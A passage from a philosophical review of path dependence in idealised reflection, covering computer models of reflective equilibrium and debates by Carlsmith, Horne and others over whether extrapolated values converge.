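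| She must accept a lesson first | 0.75 and 0.25 (gap 0.5) | 0.875 and 0.125 (gap 0.75) |

The shared lessons draw the groups together under the first rule but drive them apart under the second, because each group then accepts only the lesson it already agrees with. A single measurement of the gap between the groups, however precise, cannot distinguish the two rules, because they differ in whether the gap shrinks or grows when the groups have the same experiences.

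None of these experiments has this design. The ReSource project came closest, with two orders of the same lessons, but it did not then put both cohorts through the same further training. In the Hajj study, even the difference between going and not going may have been temporary, because people who lost the lottery could apply again, and those who had lost two years running received a visa automatically. Nobody has compared the early pilgrims with the late ones after both had gone.

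A short-run difference, then, is not evidence that people would still differ after much longer reflection. It is also a mistake to infer from an experiment that found no difference that they would agree. In the toy model, a Ruth at 0.59 and a Ruth at 0.61 would look identical in any survey, yet they can end at opposite extremes. The ReSource project found no order effect, and the 2015 study found no effect on philosophers' principles, but both results are compatible with differences this small.

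The philosophers also lacked knowledge that an idealised person would have, because nobody told them how they would have rated Switch if it had come second and then asked them to decide again. With that knowledge, those who read the stories in different orders might have settled on the same rating, and one could dismiss the original gap as a kind of noise. Or each might have found a reason to keep her original answer. Researchers could run this test in an afternoon, and it would address the question about ideal reflection more directly than another demonstration that order affects first reactions.

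Experiments on people so far support a fairly narrow conclusion, that different lessons can change what ordinary people say and do, sometimes for months, and that the order of a few examples can change even experts' judgements. No trial has followed how these differences develop over hundreds of further steps, so researchers have had to use simulated reasoners to study that.

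## Computer models of reflective equilibrium, from 2021

Philosophers suspected long before the computer models that a person who adjusts her judgements and principles to each other could end in many different equilibria. Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, describes two versions of the charge. Bonevac, in *Reflection without Equilibrium* (2004), is among those who think the process is path dependent, either because the order of operations matters or because a person may have several permissible adjustments. Kelly and McGrath, in *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010), granted for the sake of argument that a person with a given starting point would reach only one result. They objected that people with different starting points would reach different results, which made the method look too weak to justify anyone's views.

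Kelly and McGrath object that the outcome depends on who starts the process, while Bonevac objects that it depends on the route. Bonevac's objection is more fundamental, because if Ruth alone could reach two different final views, two people who both began with exactly her views could also end up disagreeing. Freivogel complains that both kinds of critic argued from general theories of belief change because they had no precise statement of the method to test.

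### Commitments, a theory and a score

Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, turned the method into rules a computer can follow. Their model starts with a fixed list of sentences about some topic, together with their negations, and a fixed list of valid arguments that determine which sentences imply which others. A person's commitments are the sentences she currently accepts. She may take no position on some sentences, and her commitments may conflict in ways she hasn't noticed, but she never accepts both a sentence and its negation. Her theory is a consistent set of principles drawn from the same list, and its content is everything that follows from those principles.

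Three measures determine how good her position is. Each has a maximum of 1, and N is the number of sentences, not counting negations.

- Account is 1 − (a/N)². To find a, add 1 for every commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and 0.3 for every sentence that it implies but she does not yet accept.
- Systematicity is 1 − ((p − 1)/c)², where p is the number of principles and c is the number of sentences in the theory's content.
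- Faithfulness is 1 − (f/N)², where f is the number of her starting commitments that she has dropped or denied. New commitments cost nothing.

The achievement function, Z, combines them. With the weights that Beisbart and colleagues used in their examples, it is

Z = 0.35 × account + 0.55 × systematicity + 0.10 × faithfulness.

The person first picks the theory with the highest Z, given her commitments. Then she keeps that theory and picks the commitments with the highest Z. She alternates until neither step changes anything. Beisbart and colleagues call this stopping point a fixed point. They prove that she always reaches one, because Z never falls and there are only finitely many positions. So nobody in this model swings back and forth for ever, unlike Ruth in the toy model when every lesson moved her.

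### Four sentences worked by hand

Freivogel gives an example small enough to check on paper. It has four sentences.

- Judge: a judge must not frame an innocent person, and have her executed, to stop rioters killing five hostages.
- Switch: in the trolley problem, a bystander may divert the trolley towards the one person.
- Bridge: a bystander must not push a man into the trolley's path.
- Letting Die: one must let five people die if saving them requires killing one.

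Letting Die implies Judge and Bridge but contradicts Switch. Suppose a woman at first accepts Judge, Switch and Bridge, and has no view on Letting Die.

One theory open to her restates her three judgements. It fits them almost perfectly, with a penalty of only 0.3 because Switch implies that Letting Die is false, which she has not yet said. Its score for account is 1 − (0.3/4)² = 0.994. But its three principles imply only four sentences, counting themselves, so its score for systematicity is only 1 − (2/4)² = 0.75.

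Letting Die on its own has a systematicity of 1. It contradicts Switch, which adds a penalty of 1, and she does not yet accept Letting Die, which adds 0.3. Account is therefore 1 − (1.3/4)² = 0.894.

| Position | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting commitments, theory that restates them | 0.994 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.861 |
| Starting commitments, Letting Die as theory | 0.894 | 1 | 1 | 0.963 |
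| Switch denied, Letting Die accepted | 1 | 1 | 0.938 | 0.994 |

She therefore adopts Letting Die as her theory. Next, she could keep Switch despite the conflict, for a Z of 0.978, but denying Switch gives a higher Z. No further change raises Z, so she stops. Here the demand for a simple theory leads her to reject a judgement that most people share, and someone who is confident about Switch may reasonably think the weights are wrong.

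### The place where she stops and the best place

A global optimum is a position with the highest possible Z, given where the person started. The woman above reached one, but the rules don't guarantee it.

If the weights are changed to 0.70 for account, 0.20 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness, the theory that restates her judgements scores higher at the first step, by 0.946 to 0.926. She adds the denial of Letting Die to her commitments, reaches a Z of 0.95, and stops. Accepting Letting Die and denying Switch would give her 0.994, but she can't get there because she would have to change her theory and her commitments together. If she changes only the theory, Z falls to 0.825, and if she changes only the commitments, it falls to 0.769.

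Smaller steps can make this worse. Suppose she has the original weights, starts with the theory that restates her judgements, and can change her mind about only one sentence at a time. Her best first move is to drop either Judge or Bridge from the theory, and the two are exactly tied. If she drops Bridge, she then gives up Bridge as a commitment, drops Switch from the theory, and gives up Switch as a commitment too. She stops with a single belief, Judge, and a Z of 0.975. If she drops Judge first instead, she ends up with only Bridge. So the same woman, with the same judgements and weights, has three possible endings, depending on the size of her steps and a random choice between tied moves.

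Whether this should worry a defender of the method depends on what justifies a view. Beisbart and colleagues distinguish proceduralists, who hold that a person is justified because she followed the right rules, wherever they led, from consequentialists, who see the rules only as a means of reaching a good position. A consequentialist can treat the woman's stopping at 0.95 or 0.975 as a search failure that a better reasoner would avoid. An idealised reasoner could presumably compare every position at once, so this kind of path dependence would not affect her.

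### An exact tie

No amount of searching helps when two different positions share the highest score, as in one of the examples Beisbart and colleagues built. The example uses seven bare letters, but one can read it as a version of Ruth's problem.

Ruth starts with five commitments: (1) she should compare charities by their results, (2) a stranger's need should count as much as a cousin's, (3) she should sell the house, (4) she owes her relatives help that she doesn't owe strangers, and (5) she should keep up her family's yearly gift to the congregation. Two principles are available, and they exclude each other. "Give wherever the money does most good" implies 1, 2 and 3 and contradicts 4. "Put the people who raised you first" implies 3, 4 and 5 and contradicts 2.

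At the first step, two theories tie at 0.970. One combines loyalty to the people who raised her with comparing charities, and the other combines doing the most good with the yearly gift. The computer picks one at random. If it picks the first, she brings her commitments into line with that theory, finds that comparing charities is no longer worth a separate principle, and ends with loyalty as her only principle. If it picks the second, she ends with doing the most good. Both end points score 0.992, and nothing scores higher.

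The two Ruths agree about selling the house but contradict each other on both principles, the one about strangers and the one about relatives. Ruth had no teacher, was in no particular mood and made no mistake, so this is a clearer example of reflection having several possible end points than any that depends on teachers.

Exact ties may occur only because every commitment counts equally. If Ruth were slightly surer of what she owes her relatives than of what she owes strangers, loyalty would win. Beisbart and colleagues say that such weights for commitments would be easy to add. That would give Ruth one answer, but a tiny difference in confidence would have decided it, and her confidence on a given morning may be the sort of accident Marcello had in mind in 2008.

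### Twenty-six thousand starting points

To find out how common such cases are, Freivogel generated 13,000 random sets of arguments over seven sentences. He gave each set two random sets of starting commitments, for a total of 26,000 starting points. He set the weights to 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness, after a search for weights that often led to full equilibrium. A full equilibrium is a global optimum in which the theory implies every commitment and nothing else.

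The computer followed every branch wherever there was a tie. From 13,621 of the starting points, or 52 per cent, the process could reach at least one full equilibrium. Of these, 77 per cent could reach exactly one and 23 per cent could reach several. This supports Bonevac, since the same person with the same arguments sometimes had more than one fully justified place to stop, though usually there was only one.

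The figure of 77 per cent leaves out nearly half of the starting points, from which no run ended in full equilibrium. Freivogel excludes them on the grounds that a critic can't blame the method for disagreements between people who have not finished applying it. That is fair to the method, but what happens from those starting points also matters for Ruth, or for a machine that extrapolates her values.

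Agreement between different starting points was much rarer. In 2,444 pairs, each starting point led to exactly one full equilibrium, and the two equilibria were the same in 648 of those pairs, about 27 per cent. Freivogel calls this respectable for random starting points, and he doubts that realistic inquiries would do better, because longer lists of sentences offer more chances for ties. He concludes that philosophers should stop expecting the method to give a unique answer.

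He also tried two weaker tests of agreement. Two positions are compatible if a person could accept both without contradiction. Among pairs that reached full equilibrium, 7 per cent had compatible starting positions and 31 per cent had compatible end points. Part of this gain came from people removing contradictions from their own views, since someone who contradicts herself is automatically incompatible with everybody. Reflection also made 17 per cent of the initially compatible pairs incompatible.

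The other test scores the similarity of two positions from 0 to 1, and a contradiction counts twice as heavily as a point on which only one person takes a view. (The two Ruths at the end of the tied example score 0.29.) Average similarity rose from 0.46 to 0.57.

### Whether anything goes

Some critics fear that reflective equilibrium could justify whatever a person happens to believe. Freivogel tested this by running a computer model on 30 sets of arguments, starting each from all 2,186 possible sets of commitments. Typically, about 870 of these starting points led to a full equilibrium, but they reached only about 22 different equilibria, so the process discards most positions.

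In all 30 sets, every sentence belonged to some full equilibrium, and so did its negation. Depending on the starting point, a person could therefore end up justified in believing or denying any sentence on the list.

This almost never happened when the starting commitments were held fixed. Only 8 of 30,879 starting points had several end points that between them affirmed and denied everything. In the model, then, where a person ends up depends far less on the path she takes than on the commitments she starts with. That is good news for an ideal advisor theory, which concerns only Ruth, but a proposal like CEV has to deal with both kinds of dependence.

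Freivogel argues that people would not stop at the remaining disagreement. If they learned that others had reached a very different equilibrium, they would have reason to doubt their own and revise it again. The simulated people can't do this because they never learn what the others think.

### What raises and lowers agreement

Freivogel repeated the study with other weights.

| Account / systematicity / faithfulness | One end point from one start | Same end point from two starts | Compatible end points |
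|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 / 0.55 / 0.10 | 83% | 34% | 57% |
| 0.55 / 0.35 / 0.10 | 77% | 27% | 31% |
| 0.70 / 0.20 / 0.10 | 78% | 31% | 31% |
| 0.55 / 0.20 / 0.25 | 79% | 24% | 30% |
| 0.46 / 0.10 / 0.44 | 78% | 15% | 23% |

He thinks systematicity brings people together because few theories are simple and imply a lot, so people who want such theories have fewer to choose from. The top and bottom rows fit this explanation, but the middle rows fit it less well. With faithfulness fixed at 0.10, raising systematicity from 0.20 to 0.35 made shared end points slightly rarer. The weights must add up to 1, so raising one means lowering another. Each row also describes a somewhat different sample, because it includes only the pairs that reached full equilibrium under those weights.

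Faithfulness has the more obvious effect. People who hold on to different starting points stay apart. Brandt complained that reflective equilibrium is too conservative, and Beisbart and colleagues reply that this depends on the weight a person gives to faithfulness. (Freivogel (2024), in *Is Reflective Equilibrium Overly Conservative?*, went on to examine that complaint separately.)

The weights barely changed how often a single person had one end point, which ranged from 77% to 83%. The percentages for two people varied more widely, from 15% to 34%. So changes that help people agree with one another may do little to bring one person's different routes to the same end point.

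More agreement also doesn't prove more wisdom, since people would all agree if they had to adopt the first principle on the list. A preference for simple theories is easier to defend than that rule, but Ruth's religious teacher might say that a person's duties are many and untidy, and that wanting to derive them all from one principle is itself a product of rationality training.

### The larger test of 2024

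Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, ran the model on a far wider range of set-ups, 576,000 in all. They combined 200 sets of arguments over six to nine sentences with 20 starting points for each number of sentences, 36 settings of the weights and four variants of the model. Because they followed every tied option, these set-ups produced more than four million branches.

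Two of the variants keep the squaring in the formulas for the three measures, and the other two drop it because Freivogel and Cacean found no stated reason for it. In each pair, one variant lets a person consider every possible theory or set of commitments at each step, and the other lets her change her mind about only one sentence. Freivogel and Cacean compare positions to the squares of a chessboard. An ideal reasoner sees the whole board, a person in the original model sees one row or column at a time, and a person who changes one sentence at a time sees only the squares next to her.

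| Variant | Fixed points that are global optima | Global optima that some run reaches | Fixed points that are full equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (squared, large steps) | 76% | 49% | 9% |
| Squared, small steps | 33% | 27% | 5% |
| Unsquared, large steps | 73% | 33% | 23% |
| Unsquared, small steps | 45% | 14% | 20% |

Beisbart and colleagues had found a higher success rate, 95 per cent, in 500 runs on the arguments of their seven-letter example. The lower figures from 2024 are averages over all 36 settings of the weights, including many that nobody would recommend, and Freivogel and Cacean found that results varied a good deal between settings. When systematicity had more weight than account, the unsquared model with small steps found global optima about as reliably as either model with large steps.

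Still, small steps did much worse on average, and their success fell as the list of sentences grew. If Ruth improves by small approved steps, as proposed, her risk of stopping at a local optimum may likewise grow with the amount she has to think about. The small-step runs also had many more ties, but the resulting branches often rejoined and ended at the same fixed point.

In 58 per cent of the set-ups there was more than one global optimum, and on average there were about five. This is more troubling for theories of the ideal self, because even a reasoner who could compare every possible position, without having to search, would still face a choice in those set-ups. The 58 per cent figure is much higher than the 23 per cent in Freivogel's earlier study, largely because that study counted only full equilibria, and only those that a run could reach.

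The less weight a person gave to faithfulness to her starting commitments, the further apart these equally good end points lay. In the 2023 study, giving less weight to faithfulness had tended to help different people reach the same end point. So if Ruth and her brother give it less weight, they are more likely to agree, but when Ruth has several best end points, those end points will be further apart.

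Freivogel and Cacean decline to recommend any one variant for general use, since each does well under some conditions and badly under others. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) used a different model and found it surprisingly hard for a community to converge on a small number of equilibria, even though they guaranteed that every simulated person would reach her own equilibrium and constrained how people deliberated. This is compatible with Freivogel's more encouraging results, because pairs of people can move closer together while a large group remains spread over many positions.

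Modelling has since become an established part of research on the method. *Reflective equilibrium* (Brun, Betz and Beisbart, 2025) introduces a collection of papers on how to conceive of, formalise and apply it.

### Small lists and fixed standards

Applications of the method can need far more than seven or nine sentences. Freivogel and Cacean mention a reconstruction of one philosopher's article on the trolley problem that needs 25 sentences, which gives about 850 billion possible sets of commitments to compare at a single step. Another application, to the principle that people should take precautions against uncertain dangers, involves more than a hundred sentences. Small steps make such cases manageable, but nobody can compute the global optimum to check how close the reasoner came. Freivogel and Cacean accept that their results are not a solid basis for predictions about longer lists.

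Random arguments also differ from the ones people have. Real moral principles tend to be connected with many judgements at once, and nobody knows whether this makes ties rarer or more common. The percentages describe the random sets that the researchers generated and should not be read as the chance that a real person has more than one end point.

Beisbart and colleagues answer several objections to their simplifications. Many philosophers think a person should also bring in background theories, for example about psychology or the nature of persons, and the list of arguments can include whatever follows from these. The list could also include arguments that make a conclusion only probable. A modeller who thinks the number of principles is a poor measure of simplicity can leave complicated ones off the list.

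None of these repairs lets the list grow during reflection. Someone who becomes a parent, or spends a year with the dying, may come to accept something she could not have put into words before. In the model, every thought she will ever have is available from the start, and she only decides which to accept. The model therefore sets aside Sobel's problem that some lives have to be lived to be understood.

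The arguments, the measures and the weights stay fixed too. Freivogel notes that ties are therefore the only source of path dependence in the original model. Ruth's two teachers could have led her to different values by changing how she judged whatever came next, but the simulations don't model that kind of change.

In the trolley example, suppose the woman takes a course that changes her weights to 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. If she reflects before the course, she has already accepted Letting Die, and she has no reason to abandon it under the new weights. If she takes the course first, she keeps Switch and stops at 0.95. She starts with the same judgements and finishes with the same weights in both cases, but she reaches opposite views about the trolley.

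A perfect reasoner would avoid this particular split. The best position depends only on where Ruth started, what implies what, and the weights she uses at the end. Here these are the same in both orders, so she would accept Letting Die either way if she could compare every possible position. This would not hold if the two orders left her with different weights. If rationality training taught her to value a single principle that covers everything, and religious teaching taught her to stay faithful to what she already believed, she would finish with whichever weights she had learned to trust. A perfect search would then find a different best position for each set of weights.

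## Is there a right answer? The dispute since 2021 over who chooses the route

Even a perfect reasoner can't work out what Ruth would want until somebody chooses between the standards her two teachers would give her. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) examined three ways of making that choice, found that none works, and concluded that people must partly create their values. Since then, some writers have reached similar conclusions, while others have argued that the routes will lead to the same values, or that it does little harm if they don't.

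### A procedure that has to produce values

Carlsmith had leaned towards idealising subjectivism, the view that something is valuable relative to a person if, and because, an idealised version of her would value it. The word "because" separates this view from realism, which holds that some things are valuable whatever anyone thinks of them. A realist can agree that an ideally informed Ruth would value the right things, but would say that she would value them because she noticed they were already valuable.

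His examples of people who seem mistaken about what to value include Alfred, who wants his new puppy to be happy but doesn't know that it is a simple, unconscious robot. Like the woman with the glass of bleach, Alfred lacks only a fact. Harriet wants a colleague to suffer and wishes she didn't want it. Francene prefers holidaying in New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York, so she keeps paying to swap her tickets.

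Carlsmith describes eight people and thinks only Alfred is plainly making a mistake about how to get what he wants. He suspects that idealising subjectivism appeals to people partly because they confuse it with correcting such mistakes. For Harriet and Francene, the idealising procedure has to turn conflicting wishes into coherent values that are in some sense right for the person.

On idealising subjectivism, a person's values are whatever comes out of the right procedure, so a theorist can't identify that procedure by requiring it to leave her values unchanged. This test would work for an imaginary robot whose program contains an instruction to maximise paperclips, because engineers could make the robot more intelligent and check that the instruction had not changed. But they could also learn its values by reading the instruction, so they would have no use for idealisation. Carlsmith assumes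 that people contain no such instruction.

A theorist also cannot check the result against an independent truth, a difficulty David Enoch raised in *Why Idealize?* (2005). A good clock improves people's judgements about the time because it helps them get the actual time right. Nobody can defend calm or full information in the same way if things are valuable only once an idealised person values them. Critics suspect that theorists choose such conditions because they expect them to lead to things that are valuable anyway. Sobel's ice-cream test answers part of this charge, since a tester can clean someone's palate without knowing which flavour that person should prefer. But Ruth's two teachers disagree about what would count as a clean palate in her case.

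### The galaxy-sized self and the novel

Most versions of the theory require the ideal self to have full information. Carlsmith thinks a being with full information would be more like a god than a well-read person, so he imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This "Galaxy Joe" shows him an ideal world full of light bouncing between tiny mirrored machines, which are computing something ordinary Joe has no concept for. Galaxy Joe says that what they compute is a bit like happiness, mentions abstract jazz, and admits that it probably isn't conscious.

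Ordinary Joe could create the world galaxy Joe favours or a world of happy puppies playing in the grass. The puppies appeal to him, but galaxy Joe warns him that choosing them would be a terrible mistake. By hypothesis, ordinary Joe would agree if he went through the procedure that produced galaxy Joe. He still can't tell whether galaxy Joe has discovered something precious or become an alien, and he wonders whether that question has a right answer.

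His other case involves a person with an ordinary brain. A certain novel contains no falsehoods or logical errors, but it regularly turns its readers into egoists, who care only about themselves. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. She now sees it as brainwashing, but after reading it she would see it as the book that showed her a better way to live. The theory has to specify whether her ideal self reads it.

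One possible test counts persuasion as illegitimate if it would have worked whatever its content. This rules out persuasion by an orator who could convince people of anything, but it also casts doubt on attachments that most people accept. People become attached to whichever home town and family they grow up with, and few of them regard this as brainwashing. Ruth, for example, would have loved another congregation if her parents had belonged to it. The test also allows the conversion that the altruist fears, because the egoist novel converts readers through what it says.

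The novel is a better example of path dependence than galaxy Joe. One can object that no human needs to defer to a being as strange as galaxy Joe, but the reader of the novel remains an ordinary person. A rule that she must eventually read every book does not determine which she should read first. If egoism makes her impatient with stories of self-sacrifice, she may read them all and get nothing from them.

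### Choosing the procedure without asking her

A theorist might hope to justify one procedure without appealing to the person's own attitudes to it. Carlsmith finds full information the most promising candidate, because someone who knows everything has no reason to put off deciding in case she learns something new.

Someone might choose to stop inquiring and keep a comforting falsehood, and it is not obvious why her ideal self should have to learn the truth first. Carlsmith also asks what a dog would value if it had full information. One could perhaps gradually turn a dog, Fido, into a galaxy-sized mind, but it would be odd to ask that mind whether to euthanise Fido. If its opinion has no authority over a dog, a defender of idealised reflection has to explain why the human case is different.

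The order in which a person learns things may affect their values, even if they end up fully informed. Carlsmith compares this to ordinary life, where a man might meet a woman who loves the Stoics and has a job waiting in Delaware, move there with her, read Seneca and make libertarian friends. With another partner, the man might have acquired quite different values. Carlsmith sees no guarantee that such accidents stop mattering for an ideal reasoner who eventually reads everything.

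Knowing the facts also doesn't resolve conflicts between basic wishes. Suppose Ruth knows exactly what her money would do for strangers and for her relatives. If knowing some of these facts did not tell her whom to put first, it is hard to see why knowing the rest would. A theorist can add more conditions, such as empathy or a calm mood, but then has to defend them. Carlsmith asks, for example, why a person should decide when calm rather than when emotions are strong.

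One suggestion, which Carlsmith credits to Nick Beckstead, is to use whatever standards of reasoning work in subjects that have right answers. For example, if simple theories tend to be true in physics, people should prefer simple theories of value too. Carlsmith replies that there is no obvious reason to use standards for finding the truth where there is no independent truth to find. The suggestion would also favour one of Ruth's teachers, since rationality training already teaches people to treat moral questions much as a scientist would.

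Even if all the routes led to the same values, that would not be enough to show that those values were right. Carlsmith imagines an idea so dangerous that it captures every version of him on the way to full information, whatever precautions they take. They would all reach the same values. One might still want to say that they had all gone wrong, but idealising subjectivism may provide no basis for that judgement.

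### Asking her as she is

The theorist could instead let the actual person choose the procedure. Yudkowsky suggests something like this when he refers to the people "we wished we were". On this approach, if Ruth's reflection should include empathy or a certain way of voting, that is because Ruth favours it.

People disagree with themselves about procedures as well as values. Carlsmith compares the problem to a group that can't agree on how to vote and is told to vote on it by the best method. In his example, Bob would set up a different parliament of possible selves depending on the weather, his breakfast and the order in which he had read certain books. One could ask Bob which of these situations best represents his real plan for working out his values, but his answer might also depend on what he had for breakfast.

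Ruth's case shows how this can happen without carelessness. On Sunday, after a service, she might say that she reflects best with a teacher who knows her. On Monday, after an hour with a charity's accounts, she might say that she reflects best alone. If someone asks which view represents her, she may name the one she holds that day. Her routes now diverge first over how to reflect and then over what to value.

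Letting the actual person choose also gives her desires about her own desires an authority that needs some defence. Harriet wants her colleague to suffer, and also wants not to want this. Most people want the kinder desire to prevail, but the theorist has to explain why a desire should take priority because it is about another desire. Carlsmith adds that this approach makes people's present views about reflection infallible. But someone who discovers that her favourite method would make her give up something she cherishes may reasonably start to doubt the method.

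### Asking the person she would become

To allow for such doubts, one might use the procedure that the person would choose if she were idealised. This is circular unless someone specifies how to idealise her. One can avoid the circularity by accepting any procedure that the person it produces would choose, but Carlsmith objects that even brainwashing could pass this test.

He also tries adding more and more checks. Suppose a person's values are whatever ten copies of her would want after thinking for a thousand years. The copies may take a step of reasoning only if another ten would endorse it after thinking about that step for a thousand years. One could then ask why not use a hundred copies, or a billion years, or another set of copies to check the checkers.

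Someone who only wanted good advice could stop adding copies once the advice was good enough. But a definition of what is valuable can't depend on the result of a process if a longer process would have corrected that result. Carlsmith sees no point at which to stop extending the process, unless the answer stops changing.

### Values that a person has to create

He allows that the answer might stop changing, or that people could live with some vagueness. Even if his possible ideal selves disagree about much, hardly any of them want to eat as many bricks as possible or torture cats, so it would be a mistake for him to spend his life on either. But he doubts that the theory can do everything its supporters want.

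He draws on the philosopher Ruth Chang's distinction between passive and active ethics. A passive person treats every choice as an attempt to match a standard that already exists. Suppose she believes that she should do whatever she would do with full information, and then she gets full information. She should now do whatever she would do in her present situation, but in that situation she would try to do what she should. This reasoning is circular, and she has no better-informed self left to consult. At some point she has to choose, and on this theory her choice makes the answer correct.

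Carlsmith thinks such choices come up throughout the process, not only at the end, and remain even if every route leads to the same place. A friend told him he feared his idealised self might be like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. Carlsmith replied that the friend need not obey this self. If he would become a Voldemort under certain conditions, that is one more fact about him, and he can decide how to respond to it.

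On this view, ideal selves are still useful as advisors. Carlsmith sometimes imagines a ghost of himself that can travel anywhere in space and time and watch how different choices turn out. He trusts it partly because it is not much cleverer than he is. He can also imagine the ghost founding a civilisation, with copies of itself and its own technologies. At first he would readily defer to these ghosts. As they became harder to understand, he would have to decide whether to keep listening, and he thinks that decision would become less and less like discovering an answer.

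A reader objected that different councils of ghosts, and different ways of consulting them, would lead him to different decisions, and that nobody can step outside their own history to compare them all. Carlsmith agreed that consulting ghosts does not remove this divergence. But he thought that taking responsibility for the decision still changes a person's situation, because she no longer needs one particular set of ghosts to already have the right answer.

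The weak point in Carlsmith's account is the creative choice itself. It must not follow a standard, because the person would then have to search for the right standard again, but it should also differ from a coin toss. He admits that he hasn't worked out how it differs. He suggests that someone who chooses what to live for is not indifferent afterwards, unlike someone who picks between two identical boxes of cereal. That seems true, but if a coin toss sent Ruth to a teacher who changed her, she would not be indifferent afterwards either.

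### Greenie and her trustees

Horne (2022), in *Too many cooks*, reached a similar conclusion by starting from the problem that a person's reasons often fail to single out one best thing to do, whether with a morning or with a life. Philosophers have mostly treated this as a problem for people who believe in objective values, since so many things are valuable. A subjectivist might hope to do better by measuring all of a person's desires on one scale of strength.

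Horne argues that idealisation makes the subjectivist's position worse. Idealisation removes some options, as when someone learns that her glass of gin is really petrol. But it also adds others, because she may have reason to try a fruit she has never heard of if she would love it. Once we count everything she would want if she knew about it, very many lives could suit her.

His main example is Greenie, who wants health, friendship and interesting work, and above all wants to protect the environment. She could do well as a conservationist in the Andaman Islands, a climate scientist in New York or a green-technology banker in Brussels. She might also find a purposeful life, with loyal friends, as a terrorist who blows up coal-fired power stations. A realist can rule out the terrorist's life by pointing to objective reasons against killing people, but this is harder for a subjectivist if Greenie,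 fully informed and consistent, would be content with that life.

If one ideal Greenie can appreciate all these lives, she may find several equally attractive and be unable to recommend one. If no single mind could do this, as Rosati suspected, there are several ideal Greenies, all idealised versions of the same woman. The conservationist and the climate scientist might get along, but the terrorist would despise the conservationist's comfort, and the conservationist would be horrified by the terrorist.

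Horne considers giving authority to the ideal self closest to the actual one. This does not guarantee a single ideal self, because there is no obvious way to measure closeness. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Greenie has one value of strength 5 and three of strength 2. One ideal self keeps the three weaker values, and another keeps the strong value and one weaker one. The first keeps more values, three to two, but the second keeps more total strength, 7 to 6. Horne also questions why closeness should count at all, since people idealise because they distrust their starting point.

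He is more hopeful that some voting rule could combine the ideal selves' verdicts, but he thinks the result would mean little to the person it was for. She could rarely work out what it was, and it might not move her if she learned that the selves who supported it had voted for incompatible reasons. Many people become subjectivists because they want a person's reasons to be able to move her.

Horne proposes that a person should consider which of her ideal selves she would choose to be if she were aware of them all, and do what that self would want her to do. He compares this self to a trustee, who acts in a beneficiary's interests without taking orders from her. The actual Greenie can appoint any of her ideal selves as trustee. Horne sees a similar choice in ordinary life when someone turns down a powerful job because she does not want to become the person who would succeed in it.

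Horne argues that the actual self can make the final choice, even though its ignorance was the reason for idealising, because idealisation has already removed the badly informed and incoherent options. The actual self chooses only among those that remain. Greenie can change her mind later, but she will then choose among idealised versions of the person she has become, who may have made promises and spent money by then.

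A more serious difficulty, which Horne acknowledges, is that the proposal works only if the actual self would respond to the choice in a definite way. If she might choose either of two trustees, her reasons remain unsettled. Ruth, at 0.5, might choose either because she respects both of her teachers equally. The order in which she meets the ideal selves could also affect her choice, since even philosophers rate a pair of trolley cases differently depending on which comes first. Bob's choice of trustee might depend on something as trivial as what he ate for breakfast.

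Carlsmith's version has an advantage here because Ruth makes one actual choice, which has one result even if she could have chosen otherwise. Horne relies on what she would choose in a situation that never occurs, which settles what she should value only if there is already a single answer about what she would choose. But on Carlsmith's version there may be no fact about what Ruth should value until she decides, so she can't put off the decision in order to find out.

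### Whether one of the routes must be mistaken

A realist can say that Ruth's divergence proves much less than this. If her two later selves contradict each other about what is valuable, at least one is wrong, as when two people contradict each other about a charity's accounts. Smith's theory likewise treats lasting disagreement as a sign that someone is not yet fully rational.

This would restore the right answer, but it would not help Ruth find it. Her two later selves could hold conflicting values without either having overlooked a fact or contradicted herself. At most one of them would be right, so choosing a route by coin toss would give at most a 50% chance of reaching the right values, and no chance if both were wrong. Path dependence would therefore still be a reason to distrust reflection as a way of finding the answer.

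In a discussion under the 2021 essay, Carlsmith distinguished realists who hold that ideal reflection always finds the independent truth about value from realists who allow that it may not. He had once thought that all parties could reflect in the same way and leave the theory for later, since on each view reflection is the best anyone can do. He became less comfortable with this approach when he noticed that nobody had said which procedure "reflection" refers to.

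He gave several reasons for rejecting the most ambitious form of realism, which holds that there are facts about value outside the natural world. He argued that there is too little evidence for such facts, that realists have not explained why anyone's beliefs should match them, and that many versions allow a person to recognise what is valuable and not care about it at all. His correspondent replied that a missing explanation is only weak evidence against realism, since people may not be intelligent enough to have found it yet. That is fair, and someone who finds realism plausible may keep looking for the error in one of Ruth's routes, but they need some sign of it besides the routes' disagreement.

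### Plural but good

Other people accept that reflection could end in many places but don't think this is bad news. One LessWrong contributor described a thousand copies of Paul Christiano who live together in comfort, never die, and discuss what an AI should do with the universe. The AI acts only on plans that a large majority of the copies support. The contributor expected small changes in the set-up to lead to very different plans, but would still be fairly happy with the outcome if somebody chose one such set-up at random and ran it honestly. The fact that reflection has several possible results does not make a universe of paperclips as good as those results.

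This is persuasive in the case of Ruth's money. Whichever route she takes, she ends up giving it to people who need it, and by her current values either gift is much better than leaving it in the bank. She might sensibly accept a coin toss between the two. Her possible later selves would be less willing to accept one, but neither of them exists yet.

The reply depends on how many of the possible results are good, and by whose standards. If 97 in 100 are good and three are dreadful, a person might accept those odds for a legacy but not for the whole future, because she gets only one chance at it. Nobody has counted the possible results, so the claim that nearly all of them are good is a guess. The stakes also change when something as powerful as an AI acts on the resulting values.

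Carlsmith (2024) took up this last point in *An even deeper atheism*. Yudkowsky had argued that value is fragile. A powerful AI whose goals differed slightly from human values, for example by leaving out boredom, might produce a future with almost nothing worthwhile in it. Carlsmith asks why the same argument does not apply between humans. Some of his friends would be happy with one perfect experience repeated for ever, or with a life of bliss inside a machine, and Yudkowsky gives both as examples of disastrous futures.

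Small differences between people's values matter more as people pursue those values harder. Carlsmith quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who compares moral views to train lines that share a track through the city and end on opposite sides of the map. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, agree about most everyday matters with negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. But given unlimited power, classical utilitarians might fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might empty it of life. Classical utilitarians could then disagree with each other about what perfect happiness is.

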